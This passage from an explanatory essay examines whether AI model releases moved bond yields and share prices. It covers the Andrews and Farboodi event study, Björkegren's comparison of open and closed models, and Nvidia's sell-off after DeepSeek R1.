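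The event windows also overlap heavily. Andrews and Farboodi used windows of 15 and 30 trading days on either side of each release. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fell in 2025, so on average each trading day that year was inside about two of the shorter windows and four of the longer ones. To separate the releases, they assumed that every release has the same effect on a given day of its window and that the effects add up.

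They then asked how often chance would produce falls this large. In one test, they replaced the real dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each calendar year the same, and repeated this 5,000 times. This test is valid if the timing of releases within a year is as good as random. In the other, they kept the real dates and shifted the bond yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. This allows for companies timing releases in response to one another, but it needs 199 days of data after the last release, so they dropped every release after 7 July 2025.

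They also sorted the releases by how the median Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved. If the date moved earlier in the 15 trading days on either side of a release, they counted the release as good news about the speed of progress. The date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. The figures below are *p-values*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had nothing to do with yields, adjusted for testing many bonds at once.

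| Releases | Random dates, 15-day window | Random dates, 30-day window | Sliding yields, 15-day window | Sliding yields, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 where the forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where the forecast moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

So yields fell mainly around the releases that came with an earlier AI forecast. The size of the forecast change mattered too. Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far the 20-year bond yield moved. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.59 in the shorter window but only 0.17 in the longer one, and the 0.17 could easily be chance.

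The declines held up under several checks. One of the release dates, 14 March 2023, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, when yields were falling for reasons unrelated to AI, but leaving out any single date made little difference. Leaving out certain pairs or sets of three made the result statistically insignificant, though the direction stayed the same. Long-term yields also fell more around the release dates than around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or the big technology companies' conferences.

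Sorting the releases by the change in the Metaculus forecast assumes that each release moved the forecast. The median forecast can also move because different people are forecasting, because time has passed, or because of other AI news in the same six weeks. Anything else that moved both the forecast and bond yields in those weeks would produce the same pattern. The releases of 24 and 27 February 2025 are three trading days apart, so their shorter windows share 28 of 31 days and their forecast changes are almost the same measurement. The 17 cases of good news therefore provide far fewer than 17 separate pieces of evidence.

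It is also odd that yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were good news in other respects. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose an average of 1.3 percentage points around the other 17 releases and 0.5 points around these 13. But that probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room left to rise, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the first few releases.

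### How the interpretation changed

The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI*, released in July 2025, covered only 2023 and 2024, partly to avoid the tariff announcements of 2025. It included the Chinese company DeepSeek. Andrews and Farboodi wrote in the abstract that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth.

Andrews and Farboodi had expected releases to bring unusually large changes in yields, some up and some down, as some models impressed investors and others disappointed them. Instead, the changes were of ordinary size but tended to be downward. That is evidence against big surprises at each release, but it doesn't rule out a small, steady effect. The changes often exceed 0.3 points, so shifting them by 0.1 points would barely alter their average size.

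Andrews and Farboodi's September 2025 version covered the same period but added forecasts from Metaculus, where some predicted dates for AI's arrival had moved earlier around the releases. This made disappointment with the technology a less likely explanation. Investors might have been impressed by AI but pessimistic about its effect on people's spending. The abstract referred to lower expected growth, a smaller chance of extreme outcomes, or both.

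Marginal Revolution reprinted that abstract in a post titled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* and answered the question "No". Andrews and Farboodi had concluded nearly the opposite, that investors did take the possibility seriously, because AI news was moving the prices of bonds unrelated to AI. The blog's answer fits one of their two explanations, that investors had come to think extreme outcomes less likely. Their other explanation is that investors expect AI to slow national consumption growth, which would mean investors do believe AI will have large effects.

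A summary from Farboodi's own university, MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, made a more basic mistake. It said that bond prices had fallen, when yields had fallen and prices had therefore risen. In the article, Andrews called the fall in yields "very, very surprising". Farboodi suggested that investors might expect AI to displace workers, or to enrich entrepreneurs at everyone else's expense, but added that she and Andrews had no specific evidence for either explanation.

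By July 2026 the abstract no longer mentioned pessimism or lower growth. It said that investors "may take seriously the possibility of transformative impacts from AI", without saying whether those impacts would be good or bad. The yields had still fallen, but economists had meanwhile proposed several ways in which good news about AI could lower them.

The estimates had also become implausibly large in total. In a simple model with γ set at 2, the average release in the July 2026 version lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that comes to about 1.5 points, most of the growth Americans are used to. If investors had instead revised only the chance of extinction or limitless abundance, the yearly chance would have fallen by 2.9 points in total. It must then have started at 2.9% or more, which implies at least a 45% chance over twenty years. Few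 investors can have believed that in November 2022, and they would have had to abandon most or all of the belief by the end of 2025.

News between releases may have pushed yields back up, so the falls don't necessarily mean that beliefs changed this much overall. But the repeated falls are suspicious because changes in a bond price, like changes in a good forecast, should have no predictable direction. If yields reliably fell around releases, traders could have bought long-term bonds whenever a release looked close, and their purchases should have lowered yields before the next one. Investors might have learned slowly and so been surprised in the same direction repeatedly. The pattern could also be partly luck.

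### Open and closed models

Most of these models were *closed*, meaning that people can use them only through the company that made them. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the analysis with 47 releases up to August 2025, 24 of them closed and 23 open. The open ones included models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

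Yields on 30-year bonds were 0.18 percentage points lower 15 trading days after the release of a closed model and 0.13 points higher after the release of an open one. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. The effect also did not vary meaningfully with the model's quality, with whether the Metaculus date had moved earlier or later, or, among open models, with whether a Chinese company had made it.

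Part of the disagreement with Andrews and Farboodi comes from the choice of releases. Their 30 releases were all of closed models, and yields fell around closed releases in both studies. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around the good-news releases, but the result was less statistically significant. Björkegren's list has more open models, including smaller ones from Google and OpenAI.

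The mixture may also explain why sorting by Metaculus worked for them and not for Björkegren. If good news about closed models lowers yields and good news about open models raises them, the effects will cancel when the two kinds of news are pooled. Björkegren checked the two groups separately and found a pattern like this, but described the estimates as extremely imprecise.

The two studies also disagree about some dates. Björkegren and the first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* date xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, but the July 2026 version dates it to 15 May. The first version dates DeepSeek's V3 model to 26 November 2024, a month earlier than both later papers. When a study has a few dozen events, small decisions like these can affect its results.

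Overlapping windows are an even bigger problem when the two kinds of release are supposed to have opposite effects. OpenAI released an open model on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5, a closed one, two days later. Their windows share 29 of 31 trading days and so capture nearly the same movement in yields. Any estimate that one release raised yields and the other lowered them therefore comes from other releases.

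More data would help, but it will accumulate slowly. Suppose a yield typically changes by 0.06 percentage points a day, which implies a typical change of about 0.33 points over 30 trading days. A study would then need about 85 non-overlapping windows, or roughly ten years of trading, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 points. Shorter windows need fewer events, but they would miss the decline that seems to start two weeks before the event.

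Researchers could run a stronger test on the models released since December 2025 by publishing the list of companies, the rule for dating a release, the length of the window and the predicted direction before looking at the yields. If yields again fell around closed releases and rose around open ones, chance would be a much less likely explanation. A forecast of each model's abilities made just before its release would also let researchers measure the surprise without relying on how Metaculus forecasts moved afterwards.

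### What falling yields could mean

Even if AI releases do lower yields, the fall could mean that investors expect AI to either raise or lower growth. The simplest interpretation is that they expect consumption to grow more slowly or think extreme outcomes are less likely.

Andrews and Farboodi tested part of this by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay out on the same date. Both would be worthless after extinction or in a world of limitless abundance, so a change in the chance of such an outcome should change both prices by the same percentage. Ordinary bonds gained more, at least among those with nine or more years to run, though the difference was only marginally significant. It suggests that a smaller chance of such outcomes isn't the whole explanation, and that investors also lowered their forecasts of inflation in the distant future.

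Another possibility is that investors expect AI to make the country richer and to concentrate the gains. In Maresca's second model, AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets. The households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend, so they save more and the yield falls. A related argument is that wealthy households save a larger share of their money, so if AI makes them wealthier, they will save more and put some of it into government bonds. In this version, consumption can rise for nearly everyone while yields fall.

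Good news about AI could also make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a blog post from The Two Cents by the finance researchers Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, uses official budget estimates to show why. If annual productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the American government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending such as pensions. Faster growth should have the opposite effect, leaving more money to repay bondholders. The researchers calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points.

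They found that ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days around the releases in the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. They calculated that a rise of only about 0.013 points a year in investors' growth forecasts would produce this fall. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, a fall of about the same size means that investors cut their forecasts by 0.049 points. So the same change in yields can imply higher or lower growth forecasts, depending on the model.

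Other prices can help distinguish between the explanations. If government debt had become safer, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found little change in its price. The gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened, unless AI made companies safer too, but it did not widen around the good-news releases. Kung and colleagues, however, report that expected inflation fell, as they would expect if the government's finances had improved. They also warn that their argument depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue, and Congress gave away the surpluses of the late 1990s in tax cuts within a few years.

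Some economists expect AI to raise interest rates because companies are borrowing to build data centres. This may also be happening, but if so, the effect was too weak to stop yields from falling around closed releases.

Share prices might help to choose between the explanations, since Maresca's implies gains for shareholders. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia moved much differently around releases than on random dates. For Nvidia, this is very weak evidence against such gains. If its price typically moves 3% a day, it typically moves about 16% over 30 trading days, and the average of 30 separate windows would still vary by about 3% by chance. A study of this size would usually miss a 4% effect, which would be worth well over $100 billion to Nvidia's shareholders.

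### Nvidia and DeepSeek

Some one-day share price moves are large enough to stand out without averaging. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. A Yahoo Finance headline, which Björkegren cites, linked the loss to DeepSeek, which had released its open-weight model R1 on 20 January.

The explanation was that AI might need far fewer chips than investors had thought. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's best public model on several tests, and DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1. That figure left out earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips, but it was far smaller than the tens of billions of dollars a year that American companies were planning to spend on data centres.

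The pattern across companies supports this explanation. Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, fell 17%, and Constellation Energy, which sells electricity to data centres, fell about 21%. Apple, which had spent much less on AI than its rivals, rose about 3%. A general fear of risk, or a belief that AI had stalled, would not obviously have divided the market this way. The S&P 500 fell about 1.5%, so the market-wide fall can explain only a small part of Nvidia's loss.

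The timing is more awkward, because R1 had been public for a week.

| Nvidia's closing price | Price | Change since the last close before R1's release |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January (last close before the release) | $137.71 | |
| 23 January | $147.22 | +6.9% |
| 27 January | $118.42 | −14.0% |
| 20 February | $140.11 | +1.7% |

A researcher could use these prices to conclude that R1 was good, disastrous or unimportant for Nvidia. Björkegren cites the sell-off as a reason to follow prices for several weeks, since investors may need time to understand a release. But a longer window also includes more unrelated news. For example, part of Nvidia's rise before 23 January probably came from the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres.

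More people began paying attention to DeepSeek between the Friday and the Monday, although it published nothing in that time that changed what was known about its technology. Its app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and investors passed around a long essay by the programmer Jeffrey Emanuel arguing for betting against Nvidia. The episode resembles the contagious stories that Robert Shiller described. Another possibility is that professional investors needed a week to test the model and read DeepSeek's technical papers.

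Some people thought the news was good for chip makers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use much more of it. On this view, Nvidia's share price should have risen. As with Saddam Hussein's capture, people could have used the news to explain either a rise or a fall.

Nvidia's shares regained almost 9% the next day, and by 20 February they had nearly returned to their price before the sell-off. They fell much further in early April, when President Trump announced new tariffs, and passed their January level that summer. The company's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the crash. 24/7 Wall St. gave revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that Nvidia reported on 17 November 2026.

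The fear that DeepSeek would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips turned out to be wrong, at least up to the autumn of 2026. Commentators may still have been right that this fear caused the fall, because investors can sell on a mistaken belief. The recovery does not show that investors had overreacted, because they soon learned more. In early February, Alphabet said it planned to spend about $75 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres and servers, and Amazon said it would spend about $100 billion.

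Nvidia's shares fell after investors learned that a strong model was cheaper to build than they had thought, which is good news about AI progress. The shares fell because their price depended on how much of the money spent on AI would go to Nvidia, so using that price as a measure of confidence in AI would have been a mistake in this case.

### When AI progress lowers share prices

Better AI is a direct threat to some companies. In early February 2026 shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases and software, fell about 16% in a day. Shares in RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell similar products, fell more than 10%. Reporters attributed the falls to new tools from Anthropic that let its Claude models do legal work such as reviewing contracts.

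The attribution is plausible because the companies whose shares fell sharply sold products that the new tools might replace. But Anthropic had released the tools a few days earlier, so the delay raises the same question as the delay after R1. It is also hard to tell whether investors expected these particular tools to take customers away or were reminded that some later product could. A company whose value depends mostly on profits ten years away can lose a lot of value from a small rise in the risk from later products, even if it loses no customers that year.

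Later that month, reporters blamed a fall in American shares partly on an essay by the firm Citrini Research about a scenario in which AI causes an economic crisis by 2028. The essay had no new figures on any company's sales, so if it moved prices, it did so by changing what investors focused on. New tariffs were also in the news that day, and we can't tell from a fall in the whole market how much each contributed.
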